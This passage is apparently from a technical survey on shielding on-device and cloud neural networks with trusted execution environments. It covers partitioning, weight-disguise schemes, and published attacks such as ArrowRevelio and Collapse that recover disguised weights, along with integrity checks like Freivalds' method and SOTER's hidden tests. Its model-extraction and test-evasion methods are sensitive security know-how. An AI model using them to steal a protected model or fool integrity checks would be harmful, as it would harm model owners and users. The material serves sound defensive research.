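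The model owner then simulates the theft with the highest-scoring tensors hidden. Fully training a copy for every possible choice of hidden tensors would take too long, so Sun and colleagues look at how quickly the copy improves in its first rounds of training. If it learns as slowly as a copy made with only black-box access, they judge the hidden set large enough and try to shrink it.

Sun and colleagues use a similar procedure to choose which intermediate values to mask. They compare the model's internal behaviour on training images and on other images, and mask only the values that differ noticeably between the two. The last step is to choose where to process each tensor. A phone's GPU is weak, so a small calculation may finish sooner inside the TEE than it would if the weights had to be disguised and sent to the GPU.

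The TensorShield paper tests four image networks on four datasets, with the same limits on the attacker as Zhang and colleagues. The attacker's copy of the model reached 1.03 times the accuracy of a black-box copy, and membership inference was at the black-box level. On a phone-like board, TensorShield was on average 4.3 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE. It was 5.9 times as fast as GroupCover, which disguises all the linear layers. DarkneTZ and Serdab ran at nearly the same speed as TensorShield but leaked much more, so a second research group has found the same weakness in them.

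TensorShield works with models that a company has already trained, and it was tested on hardware closer to a real phone than TEESlice's desktop. Its security argument is weaker than TEESlice's. The exposed tensors still contain the effects of private training, and the model owner judges them harmless because one kind of attack could not make use of them. Sun and colleagues then evaluated the result with the same kind of attack that had guided the selection. An attacker with another training method or more queries might extract more. TEESlice's exposed weights were produced without any private data, so even a better attack on those weights could not recover private information from them.

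Sun and colleagues did not include TEESlice in their comparison, so the speed and leakage figures for the two systems come from different machines and models. Later work has mostly repeated the claims for TEESlice. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, for example, describes its protection as black-box level based on the original papers. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, assume a similar attacker, who has a public model and at most 1% of the task data, but they attack designs that disguise the weights.

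### Outputs that reveal more than a label

The black-box standard offers less protection when the model's output reveals more. All these results assume that the protected model returns only a label, but some apps return more. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker receives a full list of confidence scores. Hiding layers in a TEE does not stop the attacker from performing membership inference using only these scores, because a model tends to be more confident about images it was trained on.

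One defense is to make the model's output scores less informative. The device stores the last layer's weights as 8-bit numbers, and the model owner chooses the rounding scale that best balances keeping the outputs close to the original with making a simulated membership attack fail. On CIFAR100, the complete system reduced the accuracy of attacks on the output by about 12% to 30%, depending on the network.

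A language model's reply can give an attacker far more information than a classifier's label. A label from ten classes carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so 500 labels carry at most about 1,700. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry up to 17 bits, so a 200-token reply can carry up to 3,400. Real text is predictable, so a reply carries much less than this maximum, but it can still carry far more than 3.3 bits. An attacker can also collect many replies and use them to train a competing model.

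Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice on a language model, BART, but only on tasks where the answer is a label, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The attacker's copies averaged 55.5% accuracy when TEESlice protected the model, 56.1% when the attacker had only black-box access, and 81.5% when the model had no shield. Each task had only two possible answers, so 56.1% accuracy means the black-box attacker learned very little from the labels. The test did not measure how much the same attacker would learn from a model that writes paragraphs.

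Phones now run such models. Huang and colleagues cite the small versions of Google's Gemma 4, which generate text on the device. A partition can still meet the formal condition for such a model, since the condition only compares the partition with a TEE that holds the whole model. But if an owner can train a good substitute on the model's replies, neither the partition nor the full TEE will protect the model's commercial value.

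Measuring that failure is harder too. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the copy's accuracy on a task is within a set margin of the original's. This measure works for questions with a right answer, but a company selling a writing assistant would also want to know whether customers could tell the copy's prose from the original's.

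## Disguising the weights on the user's device

TEESlice needs a suitable public backbone, and TensorShield leaves some privately trained weights exposed. Weight obfuscation avoids both problems. The GPU computes with a secretly altered copy of the weights, and the TEE corrects the results. A company can apply this to a model it has already trained, and the GPU still does most of the multiplication. Researchers have broken most of these designs, mainly because the TEE has to be able to undo the disguise with little computation.

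### Why the disguise cannot be fully random

For a layer with weights W and input x, Zhou and colleagues describe the general scheme in three steps:

1. The TEE applies a secret transformation O to the weights and releases the result, W̃ = O(W), to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies the layer's input by the disguised weights and returns xW̃.
3. The TEE turns xW̃ back into xW and performs the non-linear step that follows.

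The obvious disguise, adding a matrix N of random numbers so that W̃ = W + N, saves the TEE no multiplications. The TEE has to subtract xN from the result to recover xW, and because N is as large as W, computing xN takes as many multiplications as computing xW directly.

Slalom's TEE can compute its corrections in advance because they do not depend on the user's input. Here the correction xN depends on that input, so the TEE cannot compute it until the input arrives.

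Restoring xW must therefore take far less computation than the multiplication itself. If the TEE has to restore the result after every layer, the transformation must have a simple structure, which an attacker can look for in the disguised weights.

### Four building blocks

Zhou and colleagues found that most published disguises use one or more of four operations. The table shows how many multiplications the TEE needs to undo each operation for a single token in a 4,096 by 4,096 layer. Computing the layer itself for that token takes 16.8 million.

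| Building block | What the GPU receives | How the TEE restores xW from the GPU's result y | Multiplications in the TEE | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation Π, which reorders the columns | WΠ | yΠ⁻¹ | None | TransLinkGuard |
| Scaling D, which multiplies each column by a secret number | WD | yD⁻¹ | 4,096 | SOTER, TSQP |
| Sparse mask S, which changes a few weights | W + S | y − xS | About 168,000 if S changes 1% of the weights | Magnitude, NNSplitter |
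| Low-rank mask L = AB, the product of two thin matrices | W + AB | y − (xA)B | 8,192 for each column of A | LoRO |

SOTER uses the simplest form of scaling, multiplying a whole layer by one secret number, so the exposed matrix is an exact multiple of the original. TSQP is for quantised networks, which store their weights as whole numbers with scale factors. It keeps the scale factors secret and trains the private model to be less similar to the public one. LoRO changes its low-rank mask from time to time.

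TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights of a language model differently in each layer. The TEE reorders the values passing between layers to match the next layer's shuffled weights, so a thief who copies the weights but can't use the TEE has a model that produces nonsense.

ShadowNet is harder to classify because descriptions of it differ. Zhou and colleagues describe it in one passage as a permutation with random scaling of each channel, and in another as a dense additive mask, part of which the GPU receives to help with the correction. Saini and colleagues describe transformed weights and a one-time pad on the layer's input. If ShadowNet only shuffles and scales, it has the weakness of those two operations. If it uses a dense mask, the part that reaches the GPU helps the attacker.

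Undoing a disguise takes noticeable time even when it needs little arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues timed the building blocks of these disguises on a 768 by 768 layer with 768 tokens. The GPU's multiplication took about 0.25 milliseconds. The TEE then took 0.9 milliseconds to undo scaling, 4.1 for a permutation, 7.4 for a sparse mask, and 3 to 9.5 for low-rank masks with one to four columns in A.

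### ArrowMatch: columns keep their direction

Each column of a weight matrix is a vector, with a length and a direction. Scaling a column changes only its length, and permuting the columns changes only their order. If a company started from a public model, its private training usually changes each column's direction only slightly, so the disguised columns still point in nearly the same directions as the public model's.

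Suppose a public model has the columns (3, 4) and (4, −1), and private training changes them to (3.1, 3.9) and (4.1, −0.9). The TEE multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them. The table compares the exposed columns with the public ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for columns that point in the same direction and 0 for columns at right angles.

| Exposed column | Similarity to (3, 4) | Similarity to (4, −1) |
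|---|---|---|
| (20.5, −4.5) | 0.41 | 0.9996 |
| (6.2, 7.8) | 0.9996 | 0.41 |

The matches are obvious and reveal the secret order. They are even clearer in a real model, because two unrelated columns with hundreds of entries are usually almost at right angles.

In *Game of Arrows* (USENIX Security 2025), Wang and colleagues used this observation to build an attack called ArrowMatch. According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, they showed that five widely used lightweight defences preserve these directions. After ArrowMatch finds the order of the columns, it estimates their lengths by training on labels collected from the protected model.

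### ArrowCloak: one mask for every column

The same paper proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which turns each arrow before shuffling. The TEE forms a secret mask v by adding up the private columns in random proportions. It then replaces each column wᵢ with

w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers that differ from column to column. To correct the GPU's result, the TEE computes the single number xv, subtracts qᵢ(xv) from each output and divides by pᵢ. This is cheap because every column uses the same v. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did little better than an attacker with only black-box access.

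ArrowRevelio, an attack from August 2026, exploits the shared mask by analyzing all the exposed columns together instead of one at a time. Since v is a sum of many columns, it is usually much longer than any one of them, and adding multiples of it stretches the set of columns along its direction. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of data, recovers that direction. In three models, the estimate was within 0.032 degrees of the true direction.

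The attacker can then ignore that direction. In a layer where each column has 768 entries, 767 directions remain, and the private columns still resemble the public ones in those directions. ArrowRevelio needs only the public model and the disguised weights, without queries or training data.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports tests on six combinations of model and task. ArrowRevelio matched 99.92% to 100% of the disguised columns to the correct public ones. For the three classifiers, the rebuilt models behaved almost exactly like the originals:

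| Model and task | Columns matched correctly | Accuracy of the private model | Accuracy of the rebuilt model | Inputs with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, photographs in 100 classes | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, film reviews | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

A rebuilt model for outlining polyps in medical images agreed with the original on 98.35% of its output. The other two tests used image generators. The rebuilt emoji generator kept the main subject of each picture but changed details such as accessories and background patterns. The attack on BERT took 11.5 seconds.

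ArrowCloak could use more than one mask direction, but each additional direction adds work for the TEE. The same paper measured this trade-off on BERT. The last column gives the TEE's correction work as a share of the arithmetic it would do if it performed all the protected multiplications itself.

| Mask directions | Inputs with the same answer | Correction work in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
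| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

The film reviews have only two possible labels, so 48% agreement is no better than chance. ArrowCloak protects the model this well only when the correction takes as much arithmetic as the work it was meant to save. Even then, the attack matched 99.98% of the columns, but it failed to rebuild the model because it could not separate the mask from the private weights in so many directions.

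ArrowRevelio needs the exact public model that the company started from. With another GPT-2 model that had the same architecture but was trained separately, it matched 0.09% of the columns, and the rebuilt model was right 52% of the time. The attacker can tell which candidate model is correct because only the correct one gives a clear best match for each column. A company that trained its own base model and never published it would not be exposed to this attack.

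### The claimed proof of hardness

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering weights from ArrowCloak is as hard as learning with errors (LWE), a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. In LWE, an attacker sees a random matrix A and the result

b = As + e mod q,

and has to find the secret s. The small random error e makes this hard. ArrowCloak's weights satisfy a similar-looking equation, in which the disguised weights stand in for A, the inverse of the disguise for s, and the difference between the public and private weights for e.

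*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* identifies three flaws in this argument:

- It runs in the wrong direction. To show that ArrowCloak is as hard as LWE, Wang and colleagues needed to prove that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE. They only rewrote ArrowCloak in the form of LWE, and a problem in that form may be an easy special case.
- The arithmetic does not work. LWE uses whole numbers, so the argument multiplies each matrix by a large factor Δ and rounds. The product of two such matrices then contains Δ², while the other terms contain only Δ, so the equation no longer holds.
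- The numbers have the wrong distribution. In LWE, A is uniformly random and independent of the error. In ArrowCloak, both depend on the private weights.

A concurrent paper from July 2026, *MOSAIC*, also questioned the argument but did not try to recover any weights. A scheme with a faulty proof may still be hard to break, so ArrowRevelio is the more serious finding.

Wang and colleagues supported their argument by checking that the weight changes from private training follow a bell curve, as LWE errors often do. In the later tests, all 73 protected layers of BERT passed that check, but ArrowRevelio still recovered every match. None of the 128 layers in the two image generators passed.

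### Collapse: combining the building blocks

Designers might hope that a longer combination of disguises would be safer. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that every efficient combination of the four building blocks fits a single formula:

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ.

Two scalings in a row amount to one scaling, and two low-rank masks add up to another low-rank mask. The same holds for permutations and sparse masks. Adding more disguises therefore changes only the numbers in the formula.

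The formula preserves most of the information about the columns' directions. Permutation and scaling never mix one column with another. A sparse mask alters too few entries to change a column's direction much. A low-rank mask can alter a column only along a few directions, leaving its components along hundreds or thousands of others unchanged.

Some designs change their secret keys regularly to stop an attacker from studying one disguise for long. Collapse, an attack by Zhou and colleagues, exploits these changes. Each new key gives the device's owner another version of the same weights under a different mask, and the owner can separate the weights from the masks by comparing at least four versions. Zhou and colleagues warn that changing keys more often can make theft easier. In their tests, the sparse mask stayed fixed while the other three parts changed. They outline an attack for the case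 where all four change but report no results for it.

After removing the masks, Collapse matches the columns to a public model and trains the resulting copy on a small set of labelled examples (at most 1% of the original training set). Zhou and colleagues tested it on ten combinations of model and task, using models with 86 million to 1.5 billion weights. They applied each design's transformation to models they had trained themselves, and did not attack the complete published systems.

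| Protection | Copy trained directly from the disguised weights | Copy made with Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four building blocks | 39.7% | 90.0% |

An attacker with the undisguised weights averaged 91.1%, and one with only the public model and the same labelled examples averaged 62.5%. All 60 copies made with Collapse came within three percentage points of the copy made from undisguised weights. Such defences can look secure in simple tests partly because, as the middle column shows, an attacker who starts from the disguised weights without removing the disguise does worse than one who ignores them.

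### A proposed extension

Zhou and colleagues propose two new building blocks that change the columns' directions. The first makes each exposed column a mixture of two original ones. The second mixes the rows as well, and the TEE mixes the layer's input to match. Together with the older masks, they give

W̃ = M₁⁻¹(W + S + L)M₂,

where M₁ and M₂ are mixing matrices with only about two non-zero entries in each row and column. Their inverses are equally sparse, so the TEE can still undo the disguise cheaply.

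Against this version, Collapse produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.2%, the same as with black-box access. Individual results ranged from 0.78 to 1.31 times the black-box level. A thief can always discard the exposed weights and start from the public ones, so the low end does not mean the disguise protects better than a TEE holding the whole model. The high end came from a task with two possible labels, where the black-box copy was right only 51% of the time and the Collapse copy was right 67% of the time.

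Zhou and colleagues say they are not claiming that the extension is secure in general. They tested it only against the existing version of Collapse, which looks for intact column directions, and the extension removes these. They leave attacks aimed at M₁ and M₂ to future work. ArrowCloak's history is a reason for caution, since it too stopped the attack its designers had in mind.

GroupCover, an earlier design, also mixes columns, but in larger groups. It groups columns that are close to each other, and Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker can probably guess the groups from which columns are close in the public model.

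The extension takes about as long to run as its predecessors. In a prototype, one block of BERT took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. In both cases, the GPU's multiplications took less than 1% of that time, and data transfer and work inside the TEE took almost all the rest. The prototype ran Python in the TEE and was probably far slower than a finished product would be, but the timings suggest that a faster GPU would speed up such designs very little.

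### Masks from a small fixed set

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all need a related public model. In February 2026, Saini and colleagues described an attack on a version of TransLinkGuard. Their attack does not need such a model because it targets the masks that hide the secret permutation.

TransLinkGuard's TEE has to reorder a list of values, a, before the GPU multiplies it by the shuffled weights. Anyone who could read the values on the GPU both before and after reordering could work out the new order. The TEE therefore adds a random mask, m, to the values before reordering them, and later subtracts the mask's effect, mW, from the GPU's result.

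Calculating mW for a new mask requires a full matrix multiplication. In LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, W takes 224 MB in the number format that the masks require, more than many TEEs on user devices can hold. Saini and colleagues measured over 70 milliseconds of computation per layer, or more than two seconds per token across the model's 32 layers. With a 128-token prompt, the first token of the reply took 187 seconds.

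A much faster method is to prepare a small number of masks, n₁ to n_K, together with their effects on W. For each request the TEE chooses random numbers αᵢ and uses

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K.

It computes mW by combining the stored effects in the same proportions. With ten prepared masks, the first token took 3.6 seconds, and the stored data used about 0.7 MB per layer.

Every mask is a combination of the same ten directions, out of 14,336 in this layer of LLaMA-3 8B. The device's owner controls what the GPU passes to the TEE and can collect enough masked values to identify those directions. Removing those directions from the masked values leaves the reordered values almost intact, and these reveal the permutation. The owner can then put the weights back in their exact original order. A true one-time pad would prevent this because each new mask is independent of all earlier ones.

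Recovering the larger permutation in just one layer took about 6.2 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. If all 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B took equally long, the larger permutations alone would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt model solved 82.34% of a set of school mathematics problems, the same share as the original. It also ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected system, because it no longer needed the TEE.

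Preparing more masks only delays the attack, because the attack time grows in proportion to the number of masks and a TEE with 128 MB of memory can hold at most 56 per layer. Using a random subset of the masks each time did not help either. Saini and colleagues used the same weakness to defeat the checks that SOTER and TSQP use to detect wrong results.

They ran the attack on their own simulation of a TransLinkGuard-like system and argue that practical versions would have to reuse masks in this way. But a device could prepare fresh masks and compute their effects while idle, as Slalom does. At 70 milliseconds per layer, an 800-token reply would need about 30 minutes of preparation and 420 MB to store the corrections. That is inconvenient but possible for a laptop used occasionally. Fresh masks would stop this attack but not Collapse, which needs only the shuffled weights, a public model and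 a small set of labelled examples.

### Amulet: staying disguised from start to finish

In Amulet, Mao and colleagues disguise the entire network, including its non-linear steps, and run all of it on the GPU. The TEE acts only twice per inference, to mask the input and to unmask the final answer. Amulet avoids the overhead limit because the TEE does not restore each layer's result.

Each linear layer has the disguised weights

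W̃ᵢ = Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢQᵢ,

where the Q matrices are random and dense, so they mix every column with every other. The layer's input X arrives in the form PXQᵢ₋₁, with another random matrix P on the left. When the GPU multiplies the two, Qᵢ₋₁ and its inverse cancel:

PXQᵢ₋₁ × Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢQᵢ = P(XWᵢ)Qᵢ.

The result already has the mask that the next layer requires. Disguising the weights takes a lot of computation, but the TEE does it only once, before the first inference, and can reuse the Q matrices. It draws a new P for each inference and adds a one-time pad to the input, so that the device's owner cannot choose the disguised network's input.

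Non-linear steps such as ReLU are harder to disguise. Mao and colleagues hide them because an attacker who can see their results can often solve for the weights of the layer before. But ReLU works only if the disguised values have been shuffled or multiplied by a positive factor, not mixed together by a dense matrix. Amulet therefore gives the GPU extra matrices that replace the dense mask with a shuffle. To make the shuffled values harder to interpret, it first expands each one into a block of different multiples. The GPU applies ReLU to the expanded matrix and then converts the result back to the dense form. This takes four extra matrix multiplications per ReLU step.

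Mao and colleagues tested 12 models on a laptop with Intel SGX and a consumer GPU. Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running the unprotected model on the GPU. It was eight to nine times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE, and about 2.2 times as fast as TSQP. Its classifications always matched the original model's. The disguised networks need more storage, from 27% more for ResNet-34 to about three times as much for the larger ResNets.

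These times exclude preparation. Before each inference, the TEE has to generate new masks, which took under 10 milliseconds for small image networks but about 0.7 seconds for BERT and the smallest GPT-2. The tests used GPT-2 as a classifier, which needs only one pass through the model, while a chatbot needs one for every token. If each pass needed new masks and generating them took just as long, a 200-token reply would require more than two minutes of preparation.

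Mao and colleagues also present an information-theoretic proof that the device's owner learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal, however many queries the owner makes. They state that the mutual information between the weights and everything the owner sees is exactly zero. The paper's own formulas contradict so strong a claim:

- Doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the disguised weights too, so the disguised weights reveal something about the size of the originals.
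- The expansion before ReLU multiplies values only by positive numbers. The GPU can therefore work out what share of the original values were positive.
- In attention, the masks around Q and K (here the two matrices computed from the user's text) cancel. The GPU sees the true attention scores in a shuffled order, and the proof does not cover this step.

None of these leaks reveals the weights by itself. Amulet's dense matrices also remove the column directions that ArrowMatch and Collapse rely on. However, the proof considers each layer separately, while an attacker can study all the layers together. Neighbouring layers share a Q matrix, which could be a weakness, since ArrowCloak failed because its columns shared a secret.

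The experiments with ArrowRevelio and Collapse did not include Amulet. Mao and colleagues compared the statistics of disguised and original weights and found no visible resemblance, but they did not try to steal a model. Their comparison rules out only the simplest kind of matching. An attack designed for Amulet could instead use the relations between its layers.

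## Detecting wrong results under either adversary

Masks and disguised weights keep secrets from the host, but they don't stop the host from returning a wrong result. The GPU can multiply by the wrong weights, or the host can change a few numbers before they reach the TEE. The TEE will use the wrong result unless the design provides integrity, meaning that it detects such errors.

### Who a wrong result harms

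When the cloud server is malicious, the user is the victim. For example, a hospital that pays for a large model cannot see which model the GPU runs, so the operator could save money by running a smaller one. The operator could also alter a diagnosis.

A device's owner rarely gains from a false answer, because the owner is usually the person it would mislead. The exception is an answer that someone else relies on, such as a face check that a bank accepts from a customer's phone. More often, an owner tampers with results to learn what the TEE hides, so integrity on a user's device also helps to protect the model's confidentiality. Li and colleagues describe an owner who slightly changes the GPU's results before they enter the TEE, watches how the TEE's output changes, and gradually infers the protected information. In the attack on TransLinkGuard, the owner passed the TEE a list of zeros, so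 the TEE's output contained only the mask.

A third kind of attacker breaks into someone else's device. *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an intruder who alters the obstacle-detection model in a self-driving car so that the car receives wrong navigation instructions. It also mentions a competitor who corrupts a model's answers to damage the provider's reputation.

A simple defence is to send the GPU the same input twice and compare the results. Li and colleagues point out that the host can recognise the repeated input and make the same change both times. A GPU that always uses the same wrong weights would also pass this check. Adding a fresh mask to each copy lets the comparison detect both, but the GPU still has to do the work twice.

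### Freivalds' check

Slalom uses a cheaper method, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. It checks a matrix product without recomputing it. For a linear layer with input x and weights W, the check has three steps:

1. Before any input arrives, the TEE draws a secret list s of random numbers, one for each output of the layer, and computes Ws.
2. The GPU returns a result y, which should equal xW.
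3. The TEE accepts y if y·s = x·(Ws), where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products.

If y is correct, both sides equal xWs. The table uses the earlier example modulo 97, with x = (5, 7), a matrix W whose rows are (2, 1) and (3, 4), and s = (3, 8):

| Step | Calculation | Result modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|
| The TEE prepares Ws | (2×3 + 1×8, 3×3 + 4×8) | (14, 41) |
| The TEE computes x·(Ws) | 5×14 + 7×41 = 357 | 66 |
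| The GPU returns the true y, (31, 33) | 31×3 + 33×8 = 357 | 66, accepted |
| The GPU returns a forged y, (31, 34) | 31×3 + 34×8 = 365 | 74, rejected |

Let d be the difference between the forged result and the true one. The forgery passes only if d·s is zero. At least one number in d is not zero, and once the other numbers in s are fixed, only one value of the matching number in s makes d·s zero. If the TEE draws each number in s from a set S of size |S|, the chance of drawing that value is at most 1/|S|. In the example, d = (0, 1), so the forgery would pass only if the second number in s were 0, which has a 1 in 97 chance.

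This check works only if s stays secret. A host that knew s = (3, 8) could return (39, 30), which is wrong in both entries but still passes because 39×3 + 30×8 = 357. The TEE never sends s or Ws to the GPU, so the host learns only whether a result passed. Tramèr and Boneh show that using the same s for n checks increases the chance of a mistake by at most a factor of n, so the TEE can reuse s for different layers and inputs.

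Slalom draws the entries of s from about a million values and checks each layer twice, using a separate random list each time. A wrong result from one layer has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing both checks. For a 50-layer network, the host's chance of getting a wrong answer accepted is below 1 in 22 billion.

Unlike Slalom's masks, Freivalds' check is useful against both a malicious cloud server and a malicious user device, because it requires only that the TEE compute Ws from the right weights and keep s secret. A host that substitutes a model that needs less compute fails the check because that model's weights do not match Ws. The check also catches changes made after the weights reach the GPU, which a fingerprint check done only at load time would miss. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes this threat.

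### What the check costs

For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, one check takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the layer. Computing Ws takes as long as running the layer once, but the TEE can reuse the result until the weights change. Slalom's masks require much more computation because each one needs a new correction.

The check also saves memory because the TEE can store Ws instead of W. For VGG16, this reduces the memory needed from 550 MB to 36 MB, which fits within the 128 MB limit of early SGX processors.

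Tramèr and Boneh compared verification alone, without masks, with running the whole network in an SGX enclave:

| Network | Speed-up with verification alone |
|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 times |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 times |
| MobileNet, modified to need fewer exchanges | 6.4 times |
| Standard MobileNet | 3.6 times |

The paper summarises this as a speed-up of 6 to 20 times, which leaves out the standard MobileNet. Checking a result saves less on that network because each layer does so little arithmetic. VGG16's large speed-up does not depend on SGX's memory limit, since checking was still 19.5 times as fast as computing on the same processor outside SGX.

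Cryptographic proofs can provide integrity without a TEE, but they are much slower. Tramèr and Boneh cite SafetyNets, which processed about 13 images a second on a four-layer network, while their own enclave processed more than 3,500 on the same network.

Freivalds' check needs exact arithmetic, which is why Slalom converts everything to whole numbers. With floating-point numbers, an honest GPU's rounding errors would make the two sides of the check differ slightly, and a TEE that tolerated small differences would also accept small forgeries. This makes the check awkward for language-model systems such as SpliTEE, which keeps floating-point numbers and does not check the GPU's results.

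Second, the check covers only linear layers. Slalom runs the nonlinear layers inside the TEE, but a single-point partition usually leaves some of them on the GPU. Li and colleagues found no single-point design that formally guarantees integrity.

### AegisDNN: limiting errors in cars and robots

A neural network in a car must produce correct results on time. *AegisDNN* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) considers attackers who corrupt a network's weights or intermediate values in memory. An attacker can do this with a laser, or with software that accesses memory in a pattern that flips nearby bits, and a few well-chosen flips can make the network useless.

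Running the whole network in SGX would prevent this, but AlexNet took more than 40 times as long in an enclave as on a GPU. In tests with several networks, full protection missed at least 96.5% of deadlines.

AegisDNN protects only some layers. It first measures how long each layer takes and how often faults in it cause a wrong classification. Testing every combination of layers would take too long, so a machine-learning model predicts the error rates for most of them. A search algorithm then chooses which layers to run in the enclave to keep both errors and delays within set limits. The other layers run unchecked on the GPU. AegisDNN reduced misclassification by up to 88.8% compared with an unprotected GPU, while missing at most 1.7% of deadlines.

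AegisDNN reduces the harm from faults but does not detect them, and its protection depends on the attacker corrupting only a limited amount of memory. Xiang and colleagues treat the operating system as untrusted, but argue that even a compromised one cannot easily change another program's memory. This is doubtful, because an operating system normally controls the memory of every program. An attacker who controlled the operating system could replace the entire output of an unprotected layer. AegisDNN is therefore better suited to protecting against bit flips than against a hostile device owner or cloud operator.

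### SOTER's hidden tests

SOTER tries to detect tampering by mixing the real data it sends to the GPU with test inputs whose correct outputs the TEE already knows. These tests work separately from the secret multipliers that disguise SOTER's weights.

A fixed set of tests would not work for long, because the host would soon recognise them. Creating a completely new test is slow, because the TEE has to run the layer itself to find the answer. Shen and colleagues put the slowdown for such calculations at up to 30 times. They avoid it by building new tests from a few stored examples:

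1. During setup, the TEE creates ten random inputs, m₁ to m₁₀, for each layer that will run on the GPU, and computes the correct outputs F(m₁) to F(m₁₀).
2. For each test, it chooses random numbers αᵢ and forms the input m′ = α₁m₁ + … + α₁₀m₁₀.
3. Because the layer is linear, the right answer is α₁F(m₁) + … + α₁₀F(m₁₀), which the TEE can compute quickly.
4. The TEE shuffles the test with the real data and checks the GPU's answer. If it is wrong, the TEE stops the inference.

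SOTER runs such tests with every inference. It also keeps the first two operations in the TEE, so an attacker who knows the user's input cannot immediately tell which values on the GPU are real.

Shen and colleagues tried 10,000 attacks that randomly changed the weights on the GPU. SOTER detected them all, 99.9% of them within ten tests, and raised no false alarms. The tests took about a tenth of the total running time on all six networks. However, these attacks were easy to catch because changing the weights affects the test results as well as the real ones. The experiment did not include an attacker who answers the tests correctly and changes only the real results.

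The method's tests can check only linear steps, but SOTER also puts some non-linear steps, including ReLU, on the GPU. Shen and colleagues reason that any operation that allows scaling also allows the sums in step 3. ReLU is a counterexample because it allows scaling by a positive number but does not preserve sums.

### How the host recognises the tests

SOTER's tests have the same weakness as the reused masks in TransLinkGuard. Saini and colleagues used this weakness to tell the tests from real data. TSQP uses the same kind of test.

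Suppose a layer takes two numbers and the TEE has stored only one example, (1, 2). Every test is then a multiple of it, such as (3, 6) or (10, 20), so the second number is always twice the first. Real data, such as (5, 7), will rarely fit this pattern. With ten stored examples, every test lies in the same ten-dimensional space. A layer of a large language model takes thousands of numbers, so real data will almost never fall in that space.

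Shen and colleagues checked that the distances between tests were distributed like the distances between normal inputs. That comparison cannot reveal that all the tests lie in the same small space.

The host does not know the ten examples, but it can find the space they span:

1. It records what the TEE sends to the GPU during slightly more than ten inferences, then does the same for a second group of inferences on unrelated inputs.
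2. It works out which lists of numbers can be formed by combining the recordings in each group. The real data differs between the groups, so only combinations of the tests appear in both. Finding them takes only a system of linear equations.
3. For each later transfer, it checks whether the values lie in that shared space. If they do, they are a test, and the host computes the answer correctly. If not, they are real data, and the host can return whatever it likes.

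The attack worked every time once each group contained at least ten inferences. As with TransLinkGuard's masks, neither a larger stored set nor random subsets prevented it.

Saini and colleagues tested the attack in a simulation that drew the real data from a bell curve. Values in a real network follow common patterns, which could make the shared space harder to isolate. But SOTER's published protocol seems to allow a simpler attack by an owner who controls the inputs. If the owner submits the same image twice, the real values should repeat, because SOTER rarely changes its secret multipliers. The tests are new each time, so comparing the two transfers would separate the tests from the real data.

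### Fresh tests or Freivalds' check

Completely random tests would remove the ten-dimensional pattern but would be slow. Saini and colleagues found that using fresh randomness was 37 to 55 times slower than combining stored values on their TransLinkGuard-like system, but they did not measure this on SOTER.

The TEE could save time by testing only one inference in a hundred, but it would miss 99% of isolated forgeries. A trusted server could also prepare single-use tests and send them to the device. Saini and colleagues suggest preparing masks this way, but note that the device would then depend on a network connection. Even with fresh tests, an owner could still compare two runs on the same image unless the TEE also masked the real data.

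Freivalds' check avoids this problem because the secret never leaves the TEE. SOTER has to show each test to the host and hope that the host does not recognise it, while Slalom checks the real result directly. The table compares their costs for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, using Slalom's two checks and SOTER's ten stored examples:

| | Freivalds' check in Slalom | Known-answer tests in SOTER |
|---|---|---|
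| What the TEE checks | Every real result | Only the answers to the tests |
| What the host sees | Whether the result passed | Every test input |
| Multiplications in the TEE | 16,384 per result | Up to 81,920 per test |
| Numbers stored for the layer | 8,192, plus random lists that all layers can share | 81,920 |
| Chance of missing a forged result | Less than one in a trillion | No useful limit once the host recognises the tests |
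| Arithmetic | Exact whole numbers | Can be floating-point |

Freivalds' check is safer and needs less computation wherever exact arithmetic is practical. It could replace the tests in SOTER and TSQP, because the TEE can compute Ws as easily from disguised weights. It would suit TSQP particularly well, since quantised networks already store their weights as whole numbers. SOTER would first have to quantise its networks and move ReLU and similar steps back into the TEE.

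### Checking training

Like Slalom's masks, Freivalds' check is hard to use in training because the TEE would have to recompute Ws whenever the weights change. In GINN, a cloud design, the TEE instead recomputes randomly chosen training steps and limits how much each step can change the weights, so an attacker has to tamper with many steps and risks being caught. According to *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023), GINN is 2 to 20 times as fast as training entirely in a TEE.

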